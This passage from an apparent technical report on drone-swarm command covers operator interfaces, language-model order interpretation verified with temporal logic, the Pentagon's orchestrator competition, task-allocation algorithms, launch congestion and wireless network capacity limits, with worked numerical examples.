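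There is stronger evidence that choosing a stored behaviour works better than steering. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), people in virtual reality herded 25 simulated creatures into a pen, using a helper that works like a sheepdog. They either drove the helper with a joystick or pressed buttons for stored behaviours: circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward, and stop. The buttons led to better results and a lower perceived workload. However, Yadav and colleagues designed those behaviours for exactly this task, and an operator whose task falls between two stored behaviours might well prefer the joystick.

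### Virtual and mixed reality

A flat map does not show height, which matters when two drones cross above the same street. A virtual reality headset replaces the operator's view with a computer-generated one, while a mixed reality headset adds a computer-generated model to the operator's view of the room. How the operator gives orders depends little on the display. The RISE team built its commands from flat drawings so that they would work with a mouse, on a touchscreen and in either kind of headset.

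*FleetScape*, the inspection display whose fan-out figures appeared earlier, shows the pilot a miniature city on a virtual table, with the drones, their routes and the surfaces still to inspect. Six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. Three times in each session, the experimenter paused the simulation, hid the display and asked about the drones and the inspection. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, answers about the state of the drones averaged 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Answers about the progress of the inspection held up better, falling from 0.76 to 0.70. With fifteen drones, several pilots mostly waited for alerts.

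These figures can't show how much the miniature city helped, since no pilot did the same work on a flat screen. Pilots said they used the model to plan where a drone should go, then flew it there by hand using its camera. When a drone lost satellite navigation, the model showed only its approximate position, so precise flying depended on the camera. An early version of the display automatically centred on a selected drone and followed it, which made taking control faster. But pilots complained that they lost sight of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced this feature with a gentler zoom.

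### Speech and text

Speech leaves the hands and eyes free, and most people talk faster than they type. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives these reasons for using voice control in combat, but describes voice as probably the hardest part of such a system. (DIU is the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies.) Operators who use language also don't have to memorise symbols, and they can ask for things that none of the tactics' on-screen forms include.

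Shapes are hard to describe in speech. Software cannot carry out the order "Stay out of that zone" unless the operator points at the zone or somebody has already named it on the map. Reading out the coordinates of an irregular outline would take far longer than drawing it. It is therefore sensible to give the purpose, priorities and timing in words and to sketch the places.

A language model that interprets orders can work from the operator's words, the names on the map, the list of tactics and the state of the machines. It fills in a form with a tactic, an area, an altitude, a number of drones and a deadline. Software can easily reject a form that names a tactic the fleet doesn't have, but it is harder for software to detect a complete and valid form that misinterprets the order.

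Even short military phrases leave gaps for the model to fill. According to Breaking Defense, one sample order in the guidance for DIU's competitors tells craft to hold position and save battery until they get further tasks, "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order leaves unclear what they should do if a threat does cross. A crew would know from its briefing, or would ask. A language model might also generate a question, or it might fill in a plausible answer, and an operator who heard only "order accepted" would not know which it had done.

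### Checking the order with temporal logic

One way to make a model's reading checkable is to write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. Its basic operators are □ (always), ◇ (eventually) and U (until), along with ordinary signs such as ¬ (not). The survey order might become four formulas:

| Part of the order | Formula | In words | What it leaves open |
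|---|---|---|---|
| Survey this district | ◇ seen, for each map square | Sooner or later a camera covers every square outside the zone | How sharp the pictures must be |
| Stay out of that zone | □ ¬ inside | At no time is any drone above the outlined ground | Why the zone is closed |
| Report within twenty minutes | ◇≤20 report | The report arrives by minute twenty | Whether the clock starts at the order or at take-off |
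| (Implied) Report on the survey | ¬ report U all seen | No report until cameras have covered every square | Whether a partial report would be better than a late one |

Expressing the deadline requires an extended version of the logic, because plain "eventually" sets no time limit and a drone could satisfy it by reporting a week later.

To check a plan, software turns the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows that represent events. The automaton for the zone has two states, "clear" and "violated". The arrow from "clear" to "violated" represents a drone entering the zone, and no arrow leads back. The software goes through the proposed plan event by event. If the language model has routed one drone across a corner of the zone at minute nine, the plan ends in "violated", and the software rejects it and has the model generate another. This catches a common error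 in plans written by language models, a forbidden step in the middle of a long plan that reads well.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this for robots responding to an accident at a chemical plant. Each mission has a formula for its planned tasks, combined with rules of the form □(event → ◇ response), which means that whenever a robot observes a certain event, the right response must eventually follow. In the flooded town, such a rule could require that the operator eventually gets the location of any stranded person a drone finds. The formulas determine which sequences of tasks the system allows. A language model then breaks each task into steps, and a conventional optimisation program chooses the robots. During the mission the software keeps following the automaton, and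 if no path to a finished state remains, the mission can no longer succeed as specified.

The language model supplies knowledge that would be tedious to write as rules. In one simulated gas fire, the preferred plan needed a metal mesh. An aerial drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the system switched to a plan that used water, found a source within 35 seconds and put a ground vehicle to work. Chen and colleagues report that their system completed 96% of tasks in tests, compared with 76% for the best of the earlier planning systems they tested.

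### An order that passes the check and is still wrong

Suppose the commander closed the zone because rescue helicopters are landing at a hospital at its centre. The operator draws a circle with a 300-metre radius around the hospital. The language model turns "stay out of that zone" into the formula in the table, and the planner produces five routes that stay outside the circle. The routes satisfy all four formulas, and the report would arrive at minute 18.

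On one route, a drone surveys the streets 500 metres east of the hospital at a height of 50 metres. The helicopters come in from the east, descending at about six degrees, so they are also about 50 metres up when they are 500 metres from the landing site (500 × tan 6° ≈ 53). The drone is in their way even though it is outside the zone.

The logic worked correctly here. "Stay out of that zone" could mean "do not fly over this ground" or "keep clear of whatever is going on there", and the model's formula uses the reading that fits the drawing. Translating the formula back into English wouldn't necessarily help the operator notice the ambiguity. An operator who reads "no drone will fly over the outlined area" will probably agree, because that is more or less what the order said.

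The mistake is more likely to be caught if the commander states the order's purpose. Adding "because helicopters are landing there" could prompt the model to ask about their approach path, and an operator looking at the routes might notice the one to the east. The operator could also simulate the planned flight on the map with the helicopters included, but only if someone has entered their route into the software.

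### What the volunteers did

The system built by Chen and colleagues has a person check its work at several points. Operators can correct the software's detections, guide the language model by text or voice, drag tasks from one robot to another and draw areas to explore. When Chen and colleagues removed the human check, the experts' rating of the plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from about 98 to 57. Planning time also fell, from 15.2 seconds to 2.5. The nearly 13 seconds that checking adds are worthwhile in a twenty-minute survey but too long when a collision is imminent.

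Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, used the system in three scenarios of increasing difficulty and also planned by hand. With the system, non-experts took 48 seconds to plan instead of 101, and the average quality score rose from 7.9 to 9.0. The number of interventions fell by 77%. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire fell by 49%, but stress, estimated from heart rate and skin conductance, fell by only 11.2%. (The abstract reports the 49% as a fall in physiological stress, but the results give it as the questionnaire figure.) The three experts intervened more often than the non-experts and got better plans, scoring 9.8 against 9.0, which may mean that the non-experts accepted suggestions they should have questioned.

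The volunteers compared the system with planning entirely by hand, so the study shows that automated help is useful, but it does not show that language is a better way to give orders than a library of tactics. The system could also still need frequent human input. In the full simulation, one operator supervising 40 robots made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or one every 4.7 seconds. In a trial with real machines, three operators supervised eight robots in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks, but the operators made about 50 inputs, and the software assumed that the radio network would always work.

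### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

RISE and CCAST could command mixed fleets because each team had fitted its own software to every robot. An armed force that buys from dozens of makers needs an orchestrator, which is software that turns a person's order into tasks for machines from different makers. On 13 January 2026, DIU, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy opened a competition to build one, with up to 100 million dollars in awards. DIU (2026) asks for software that accepts voice, text and touch, works with any maker's vehicles, and lets people state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. It also requires that the person always understand what the system is doing and why.

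Under the guidance to companies, the orchestrator must work when radio links come and go, and may eventually have to run without access to remote computers. According to Breaking Defense, it must also show operators how well they can communicate with the machines, "preventing false assumptions of control". This rules out, for instance, a screen that marks the survey as under way when two of the five drones never received their routes.

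Companies could enter only before the first stage, or "sprint", and had to be ready for testing within ten days of selection. Harder stages would follow over six months. DIU said that companies that failed a sprint would leave the competition and those that performed well would move straight to follow-on contracts. Particle News' *Reports say SpaceX and xAI are competing in classified Pentagon drone swarm* describes a progression from software development to tests on live vehicles.

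Most public information about the entrants comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had partnered with two of the selected companies, and that its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. A few days later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) named SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI as competitors. According to Particle News, Reuters could not confirm this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had submitted a proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google's submission had succeeded, but that the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

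The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that some defence officials also want to restrict generative AI to translating commands and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. The two are hard to separate, because translating "survey" into an altitude and a route spacing determines much of what the drones will do, and translating "that zone" into a circle determines how close they may come to a helicopter.

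Public demonstrations have shown parts of this process. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes two earlier Navy trials, one in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres and another with choreographed drones. A Pentagon video of an experiment on 8 January 2026, apparently part of a related effort, showed one lead drone and three followers hitting simulated tanks. The software company Auterion told Breaking Defense that one operator had designated the targets and its software had coordinated the rest. The experiment showed four drones coordinating from a narrow instruction, but it did not show software interpreting a plain-language order. Another company, Primordial, has shown reporters drones that respond to spoken orders, and says it has also tried them out in the field for the Army's special operations troops.

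On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the orchestrator programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes an official as saying the work is producing capabilities that reduce operator workload and speed up responses. The announcement came about ten months after the launch of a competition planned to last six months, and it named no winner. It gave no figures for how many vehicles one person had directed, how long an order took to reach them or how often the software had misinterpreted an order. The department said it would publish the results when the competition is complete.

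## How the machines divide the work

Once software has broken an order into tasks, it has to assign each one to a machine, and reassign them when the machines or tasks change. This is called task allocation. A person could do it by eye for three drones, but a hundred drones require software, and its designers must choose whether one computer assigns tasks for the whole fleet or the drones' computers work out the assignments together.

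### The assignment problem

Suppose three drones are about to search three areas for a missing walker. The table gives the minutes each drone needs to reach each area.

| Drone | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 11 | 9 |

The assignment problem is to pair drones with areas so that the total cost, here travel time, is as low as possible. Write c(i, j) for the time drone i needs to reach area j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if drone i goes there and 0 if it doesn't. With one area for each drone and one drone for each area, the software has to:

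Minimise Σ c(i, j) × x(i, j)

The best assignment sends A to area 2 (5 minutes), B to area 1 (5) and C to area 3 (9), for a total of 19 minutes. The obvious method, which assigns the shortest flight first, takes 22 minutes because it sends A to area 1 (4) and leaves B with area 2 (9) and C with area 3 (9). Sending A to area 2 instead adds one minute to A's flight but takes four minutes off B's.

However, the last drone arrives at minute 9 under either plan. The three minutes that the second plan saves leave the drones more battery life for searching. A commander who only wanted a drone over every area as soon as possible would have no reason to prefer the second plan, so someone must first decide what the software should minimise.

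Three drones can be assigned to three areas in six ways, but ten drones can be assigned to ten areas in more than 3.6 million. Software can find the best assignment without trying them all by using the Hungarian method, a textbook procedure published in 1955. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones, so a hundred drones require about a million steps, which a computer completes in well under a second. The problem becomes much harder when each drone has several tasks to do in turn, because the order also matters, and no known method finds the best plan quickly in every case.

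Now suppose B fails just after take-off. Two drones remain for three areas, and if each takes one area, two plans achieve the lowest possible total travel time of 13 minutes. A can divert to area 1 while C continues to area 3, which leaves out area 2, or A can continue to area 2 while C diverts to area 1, which leaves out area 3. The walker may be far more likely to be in one of the omitted areas than in the other, but if nobody has told the software which area matters more, it will choose between the plans using an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

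### One program decides

Both teams in the OFFSET exercise at Fort Campbell let a central program choose the robots. In CCAST, the Raytheon-led team's system, a program called the dispatcher gave each job to the nearest free vehicles with the right equipment. This method is quick, but the result can depend on the order in which jobs arrive. If such a dispatcher handles the three search areas in the order 1, 2, 3, it produces the 22-minute plan. If area 2 comes first, A goes there, B takes area 1, and the total is 19 minutes.

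RISE, the Northrop Grumman system, used an auction instead. The central program announced a job, and software on each robot replied with a bid based on the robot's distance from the job, its battery, its health and a few other factors. The program compared the bids and sent out the assignments. Because each bid sums up a robot's condition in one number, the central program doesn't need complete data on every robot.

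Taranta and colleagues kept the decision in one place mainly because this made it clear which robots would take a job and when, and because central bidding put less traffic on the radio network. But they call the program a "fracture critical component". If it failed, or could not reach a robot, the team could no longer command the swarm. Robots might have finished their current jobs, but nobody could have given them new ones.

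A company called Heron Systems had already replaced the central bidding with auctions that the robots ran among themselves, and this worked in the field at Fort Benning in 2019. A robot could then take on a job without direct contact with the control station, as long as it could reach other robots. Taranta and colleagues give no figures comparing the two methods, and RISE kept its central program. They plan to remove the weakness by running copies of that program on the robots.

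Auctions are not always the best compromise, according to earlier work cited in *Adaptive Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams for Independent and Homogeneous Tasks* (Mina, Kannan and colleagues, 2020). Where one computer can plan for the whole team, an auction may be more complicated and produce a worse plan. It may also add needless messages and computing where robots can work well without central coordination.

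### The bundle algorithm

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, describe an auction with no auctioneer. Each drone keeps its own list of the highest bid it knows of for every task, and of which drone made it. The drones then repeat three steps:

1. Each drone builds a bundle, an ordered set of tasks that it intends to do. It works out how much each available task would add to its total score, trying the task at every point in its route. That gain is its bid. Among the tasks on which it can beat the highest known bid, it adds the one with the largest gain, then looks for another until its bundle is full.
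2. The drones exchange lists with their neighbours on the radio network.
3. They resolve conflicts. The highest bid for a task wins, and a fixed rule breaks ties. A drone that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids for a route that it will no longer fly.

The process ends when the lists stop changing. The search after the loss of drone B can serve as an example, with A and C each taking up to two areas. An area is worth 20 points, minus one for every minute before a drone arrives. Flying takes 7 minutes between areas 1 and 2, 6 minutes between 1 and 3, and 8 minutes between 2 and 3. The example assumes that searching an area takes no time, which keeps the arithmetic short.

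| Round | A's bundle, with bids | C's bundle, with bids | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Area 1 (16), area 3 (10) | Area 1 (12), area 3 (6) | C drops both |
| 2 | Area 1 (16), area 3 (10) | Area 3 (11), area 2 (3) | A drops area 3 |
| 3 | Area 1 (16), area 2 (9) | Area 3 (11), area 2 (3) | C drops area 2 |

C's bid for area 3 rises from 6 to 11 between the first two rounds. In the first round, C planned to visit area 1 on the way and would have reached area 3 at minute 14. After losing area 1, C can fly straight to area 3 and arrive at minute 9, so its new bid beats A's. If C had not raised its bid, A would have kept area 3 and the group's plan would have been worse. In the final plan, A searches area 1 and then area 2, while C searches area 3. A drone reaches the last area at minute 11, and the total of 36 points is the highest possible.

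The algorithm does not always find the best plan. If B is still flying and each drone may take only one area, all three bid for area 1 and A wins it. B then takes area 2 and C takes area 3, which again gives the 22-minute plan. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that this single-task version gives the same answer as a central program that always picks the best remaining pair of drone and area.

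### What the guarantee covers

Choi and colleagues proved that the drones reach a plan without conflicts that is worth at least half as much as the best possible plan. The proof requires the scores to show diminishing marginal gains, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable to a drone because of the other tasks already in its bundle.

In a simple delivery problem, the result can fall close to the limit of half the best possible total. Drone A scores 10 for taking medicine to a village and 9 for taking it to a hospital. Drone B scores 9 for the village and cannot reach the hospital. A wins the village with the higher bid, which leaves B with nothing to do, so the total is 10. Sending A to the hospital and B to the village would have scored 18. If the two scores of 9 were closer to 10, the result would be even closer to half of the best.

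Many military tasks do not meet the condition. A pump is of little use without its hose, so a drone that has agreed to carry the pump should raise its bid for the hose. When bids can rise this way, the guarantee no longer holds, and the drones may keep outbidding each other without reaching agreement. If one drone can lift both, one remedy is to treat the pump and hose as a single task.

The guarantee also applies to points earned, not to costs, so percentages can mislead. In the three-drone search, the 22-minute plan earns 38 points and the best plan earns 41, so the algorithm achieves 93% of the best. If each area were worth 100 points instead of 20, the same plans would earn 278 and 281, and the figure would be 99%, although the routes would be unchanged. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) cites work showing that the usual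 scoring does not naturally suit the aim of minimising total cost. For a supply unit, hours flown and loads delivered are probably a better basis for comparing algorithms than a percentage of the optimum.

Later methods guarantee more under some conditions. The 2024 review describes a decentralised algorithm that guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value when each added task brings diminishing gains and never lowers the total. When an extra task can lower the total, the guarantee is 37%.

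The standard bundle algorithm needs further changes to handle mixed fleets. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the algorithm assumes similar machines and gives each task to one of them. CCAST's tactic for surveying a building needed five drones, four with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera. If drones bid separately for those five places, four may fly to the building and wait for a fifth that does not arrive. The survey describes extensions for tasks that need several machines and for machines with different abilities.

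### Late messages and split networks

The worked example assumed that both drones bid in step and that every message arrived before the next round. Radio links in the field rarely allow this. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends a version of the bundle algorithm in which drones bid and exchange messages without waiting for a common round.

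When drones don't communicate in common rounds, an older message can arrive after a newer one. Suppose drone A gives up an area because its battery is low, but another drone then relays an older message that lists A as the winner. Drones that act on the older message will leave the area alone, and it will go unsearched. The asynchronous version therefore timestamps every entry so that drones can tell which is newer.

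The opposite mistake is to let a late message erase a valid claim. In the example, A gives up area 3 after C outbids it, and A's release message must not cancel C's claim if it arrives late. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), which compares allocation methods over poor links, describes a rule under which a release clears only the outdated claim it matches, never a stronger one. In the same implementation, drones send only the entries that have changed, so less data can be lost when the link is bad.

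No rule can make up for a complete loss of contact. Suppose A and C lose contact before the first exchange. Each keeps the bundle in the first row of the table, so both fly to areas 1 and 3, and no drone goes to area 2 until one of them has finished. When contact returns, they can compare lists and divide the remaining work, but the duplicated flying time is already lost. Under a central dispatcher, the drone that lost contact would have kept its last order and received no more. It would not have duplicated another drone's work, but it might have been idle.

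Robots can search an area without being assigned tasks. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that gives every robot the same map of how important each place is. Software on each robot plans its movement so that the group spends time in each place in proportion to its importance. If one corner holds half of the total importance, the robots should spend half of their time there. The robots share a compact summary of where they have been, so each can favour places the others have neglected. A robot that loses contact still covers the whole map alone, but less efficiently. Prabhakar and colleagues tested the method on four rovers at an OFFSET field exercise. The method suits searching and patrolling, but not a delivery that exactly one drone should make.

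### Central against distributed allocation

| | Central program | Distributed bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Solution quality | Can be the best possible if its information is complete and current | Often good, with a guaranteed minimum under some conditions |
| Messages | Few, but all of them must reach one place | More, mostly between neighbours |
| Speed | One exchange, if every drone is in contact | Several exchanges before the drones agree |
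| Survival of losses | Copes with lost drones, but stops if the program or its link fails | Continues without any one machine, but may duplicate or miss tasks |

Assigning jobs centrally can take far fewer messages than having the drones agree among themselves. If a central program announces twenty jobs to twenty drones at once, it needs one announcement, twenty replies and one set of assignments, or 22 transmissions. If the same drones need ten rounds to agree among themselves, and each transmits once per round, they make 200. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* reports that an event-driven version of the bundle algorithm, in which drones transmit only when something has changed, cut communication by 52% with equally good results. The same cut here would still leave about 96 transmissions. The central program's advantage shrinks if most of the drones are out of range of the central computer,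 because other machines then have to relay their replies.

New tasks make agreement harder to keep. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies tasks that appear or change during a mission as a main difficulty for the bundle algorithm. If a search drone finds an injured person, the others may already have full bundles. Bidding again from the beginning can give a better plan, but it can also redirect drones that have nearly reached their tasks. Letting only the nearest few drones bid again is quicker, and so is dividing a large fleet into local clusters, which the same paper describes. Both approaches can produce a worse plan, because the best drone for the task may be outside the group that bids.

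A fleet could also combine the two approaches, taking its tasks from a central program while the link holds and bidding for them locally when the link fails. Running a copy of the RISE program on every robot would lead to roughly this arrangement. The changeover is difficult because some drones may still be following the central plan while others have begun to bid for the same tasks.

### Learned allocation

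Designers can train a neural network to supply the scoring rule, instead of writing it by hand, or to make the assignments directly. In reinforcement learning, software tries many assignments in simulation and adjusts the network towards those that score higher. Training can take a long time, but the finished network runs quickly. It may also learn useful behaviour that a simple distance rule would miss, such as leaving one drone near a district where new tasks usually appear.

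A cautious way to use such a network is inside the bundle algorithm. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* describes AI-CBBA, which uses a graph neural network while drones build their bundles. Average distances travelled were lower as the number of tasks grew. The drones still bid for individual tasks and resolve conflicts much as before, which limits the damage from a poor prediction because the highest bidder still gets the task. But learned scores may not show diminishing gains, so the guarantee of at least half the best possible value no longer holds automatically.

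Hand-written rules and conventional optimisation have a stronger record on real machines than learned allocators do. At Fort Campbell, where the larger swarm had 174 robots, simple rules chose robots by distance, equipment and battery. The chemical-plant system by Chen and colleagues, which ran on eight real robots, used an ordinary optimisation program to choose them. Before trusting a learned allocator with a larger fleet, a buyer would want to see it tested on fleet sizes and maps outside its training, with real machines dropping out.

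### When the machines get in each other's way

Every method so far treats travel times as fixed, which ignores the delays drones can cause one another. In the 19-minute plan, A flies to area 2 and B to area 1, and their routes may cross. If one has to hover for four minutes to let the other pass, the total becomes 23 minutes, and the plan that looked worse would have been better. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) cites earlier research on the same effect in large groups. Adding robots at first increases what the group achieves, although each robot achieves less. Beyond a certain size, adding more reduces what the whole group achieves.

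CCAST kept its aerial drones apart by having each one climb to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and plan its own route around the others, using the positions they all reported. The software also kept a safety distance between drones, because satellite navigation could be wrong by up to five metres, much more than the width of a drone. According to Adams and colleagues, the mission plans grouped the opening surveys by region to reduce the risk of collisions on the way out and back.

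A drone that found no clear route hovered and tried again, which used battery. The commander could move it to a slightly different height, or cancel its task and send it home. Both actions take the commander's attention, which is scarce, as the earlier section on fan-out showed.

The worst crowding was at the launch area, which DARPA had deliberately kept small. The team planned for 240 vehicles, but the first site it considered, a strip of road 170 metres by 7.5 metres, had room for only 130 with the minimum safety distances between them. The planned area at Fort Campbell had room for 206. Earlier exercises had suggested that vehicles often needed twice the minimum distance, which would have left room for far fewer.

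Before the exercise, Brown and Adams simulated 60 drones surveying twelve buildings, with five drones to each. They varied the distance between parked drones from two to five metres and launched the drones together or in two, three, four or six waves, 90 seconds apart. They ran 800 trials for each of the two sites. Wider spacing reduced the total time that drones spent blocked, though the benefit was small beyond four metres. Using two or three waves also generally reduced blocked time, but more waves could increase it, and the best number varied with the buildings. At Fort Campbell, a honeycomb layout that packed more drones into the same space led to more blocking than a square grid.

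Counting blockages without timing them can make the most crowded launch look like the best one. In the Fort Campbell simulations, the tightest spacing produced the fewest blockages but some of the longest. A drone stuck above the launch area counted as blocked once, however long it stayed there, and never got far enough to be blocked by traffic elsewhere.

Brown and Adams then compared the simulation with the real shift of 16 November, when the team launched as many vehicles as possible at the start. The timing of new blockages matched well, with a correlation of 0.82 (where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation for how long blockages lasted was above 0.99, but this overstates the match because most blockages were very short in both cases. The real shift had 195 blockages of less than 30 seconds, against an average of 203 in the simulation, but 46 of between 30 seconds and a minute,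 against 17. The simulation is therefore a reasonable guide to when and where queues will form, but it may underestimate how long drones stay in them. It also left out the real shift's simulated enemy, which sent many drones home early, and the commander's extra orders.

Drones that take off together tend to return together. The aerial drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, and they returned to their launch points so that people could change their batteries by hand. In the Fort Campbell simulations, a second burst of blockages began about 14 minutes into the mission. The fan-out formula applies to the ground crew too. If a drone flies for 15 minutes and a battery change takes two minutes, one person can keep at most about eight drones in use (15 ÷ 2 + 1), so 60 drones need at least eight people. If all 60 land within a few minutes, those eight people need 15 minutes to change all the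 batteries.

CCAST could hand a task from a drone with a low battery to a fresh one. For a continuous watch, the first drone stayed until its replacement arrived. For a task that could wait, the drone returned the task to the dispatcher and flew back. These handovers keep the work going, but each one adds a flight through the crowded launch area. Suppose a drone flies for 15 minutes, needs 3 minutes each way to reach its post, and spends 5 minutes on the ground between flights. It is at its post for 9 minutes in every 20, so a continuous watch takes three drones. If a queue makes it hover for 3 minutes on each flight, it is at its post for only 6 minutes in every 20, and the watch takes a fourth drone, which adds to the queue.

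The RISE team spread out its traffic. In one opening plan, the operator used timers to launch three fixed-wing aircraft first, the quadcopters a minute later and the ground robots a minute after that. During the exercise, the team also decided to land drones near a separate recovery point. Engineers wrote and tested the change in two hours, and more than seventy drones used it the same day.

Machines can do some of the ground crew's work, but drones then have to queue for the machines. At Fort Campbell the RISE team also tried the Hive, a trailer that stores drones, charges them and moves them to and from two pads on its roof. Taranta and colleagues found it better suited to keeping a few drones flying continuously than to launching many at once. If each take-off occupied a pad for one minute, launching 60 drones would take half an hour, and the first would need to land before the last had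 taken off.

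## How the force communicates and what it does when links fail

A hundred drones can use up the available radio capacity before they overload the operator. If each drone sends live video at 2 megabits a second, together they need 200 megabits a second. Sending only a 200-byte status message from each drone every second instead would take 0.16 megabits a second in total (100 × 200 × 8 = 160,000 bits), or 1/1,250 as much.

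According to Taranta and colleagues, each status message in RISE, the Northrop Grumman team's system, gives a robot's position, heading, battery level, current job and health. From these messages, the operator's map can show where each drone is and whether it needs help, but not what is underneath it.

### Sending findings instead of video

Software on the drone can examine the video and send only what it recognises. If each of 100 drones adds one 50-kilobyte picture a minute of a street its software classes as blocked, the pictures take about 0.67 megabits a second in total. The drones' combined traffic is then less than half the capacity needed for one live video feed.

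The operator sees much less, though. Software that looks for blocked streets won't send a picture of someone waving from a roof. If no picture of a street arrives, the street may be open, or the software may have missed the blockage. With 100 live feeds, one person couldn't have watched them all but could have switched to any of them.

The drones can also store their full video and send clips on request, although a ten-second clip would take 20 seconds to send over a 1-megabit-per-second link. Occasional pictures of streets where the software found nothing would help the operator estimate how much the software misses.

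The load on the network also depends on how the drones address their messages. If each of the 100 sent its status separately to the other 99, the network would carry 9,900 messages, or 15.8 megabits, a second. RISE used multicast, in which a robot sends one message to a whole group. The robots sent a message once if losing it would do no harm, and added sequence numbers to messages that had to arrive, so that a receiver could notice a gap and ask for the missing message.

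### Mesh networks

The simplest radio network sends everything through a fixed access point, as home Wi-Fi does. RISE began this way. The team had to survey each site and bring power to the access points, and the concrete buildings still caused large dead zones. CCAST, the Raytheon-led team's system, also used access points. Two neighbouring drones could exchange positions only if both were connected to an access point, which increased the risk of collision.

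RISE then changed to a mesh network, a radio network in which each machine can relay messages for the others. A robot inside a building can reach the operator through another one at the door, and nobody has to install equipment in the town beforehand. But a message that passes through three relays takes four transmissions, and each one uses air time that nearby machines might need. The team eventually wrote its own messaging software because the software it first tried on the mesh could not handle more than a few tens of machines. Too many radios transmitted at once, messages went missing, and resending them added to the congestion.

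### Why each machine's share shrinks

Better software can reduce this congestion but not abolish it. Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, worked out how much data each member of a radio network can send as the network grows. They considered n identical nodes scattered at random, each able to transmit W bits a second and each sending to another node chosen at random. The rate that each can sustain is proportional to:

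W ÷ √(n × log n)

Between 10 nodes and 1,000, the quantity under the square root grows 300-fold, so each node's data rate falls by a factor of √300, or about 17. A network with a hundred times as many nodes therefore carries less than six times as much data in total. If ten drones could each send 2 megabits a second, a thousand could each send about 0.12, which is enough for about 70 status messages a second but not for video.

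The formula comes from a trade-off over radio range. Halving the range doubles the number of transmissions each message needs to cross the area. But each transmission prevents other nodes near the receiver from transmitting, over an area that grows with the square of the range. Halving the range therefore lets about four times as many nodes transmit at once, so on balance the network carries twice as much. The range can't shrink indefinitely, because eventually some nodes lose contact with the rest. For randomly scattered nodes, the shortest workable range is proportional to √(log n ÷ n). The rate per node is proportional to W ÷ (n × range), and substituting the shortest range gives the formula.

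The model optimistically assumes that the nodes stay still and that a perfect scheduler knows where they all are and what each has to send. Drones that move and have to guess at each other's traffic would probably do worse. However, Franceschetti, Dousse and colleagues showed in *On the throughput capacity of random wireless networks* that randomly scattered nodes can achieve a rate proportional to 1 ÷ √n, which falls tenfold as the network grows from 10 nodes to 1,000. Both results describe the trend in large networks, so the figures are only a rough guide for a network of ten.

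Where the messages go makes more difference. If nodes send only to near neighbours, the rate per node does not have to fall as the network grows. Much of the coordination between drones is local, since two drones that might collide are close together. But if 1,000 drones all report to a commander through one radio that can receive W bits a second, each can send at most W/1,000 bits a second, a hundredth of what each could send if there were only 10 drones.

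Dividing the drones into groups, with one in each group relaying for the rest, saves the others' batteries. But if the relaying drones reach one another by radio, the limit in Gupta and Kumar's formula still applies to them. Mobile phone networks avoid this by connecting their base stations with cables. For drones, grouping helps mainly if the relaying drone condenses what it passes on, for example by turning twenty status messages into "nineteen working, 60% searched", though the operator then has to ask which drone isn't working.

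Directional antennas disturb fewer neighbours, so more drones can transmit at once, but the antennas have to stay pointed at each other in flight. They raise capacity, but capacity per drone still falls as the network grows, because Gupta and Kumar's upper limit does not depend on radios transmitting in all directions. Splitting the channel into narrower ones doesn't prevent this decline either. Extra relays help surprisingly little, since by Gupta and Kumar's formula it would take roughly 4,500 dedicated relays to give each of 100 nodes five times its capacity.

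Ozgur, Leveque and Tse (2007) found a way past the capacity limit by having nodes cooperate. Groups of nodes first exchange data and then transmit together, like one large antenna. According to TU Berlin's *Capacity Scaling Laws for Large Networks*, total capacity can then grow in proportion to the number of nodes. Transmitting together requires very precise timing, which would probably be hard for small drones to keep in gusty wind. A simpler way to save capacity is for a drone to carry its pictures home instead of transmitting them, if the commander can wait for them.

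### What electronic warfare does to command

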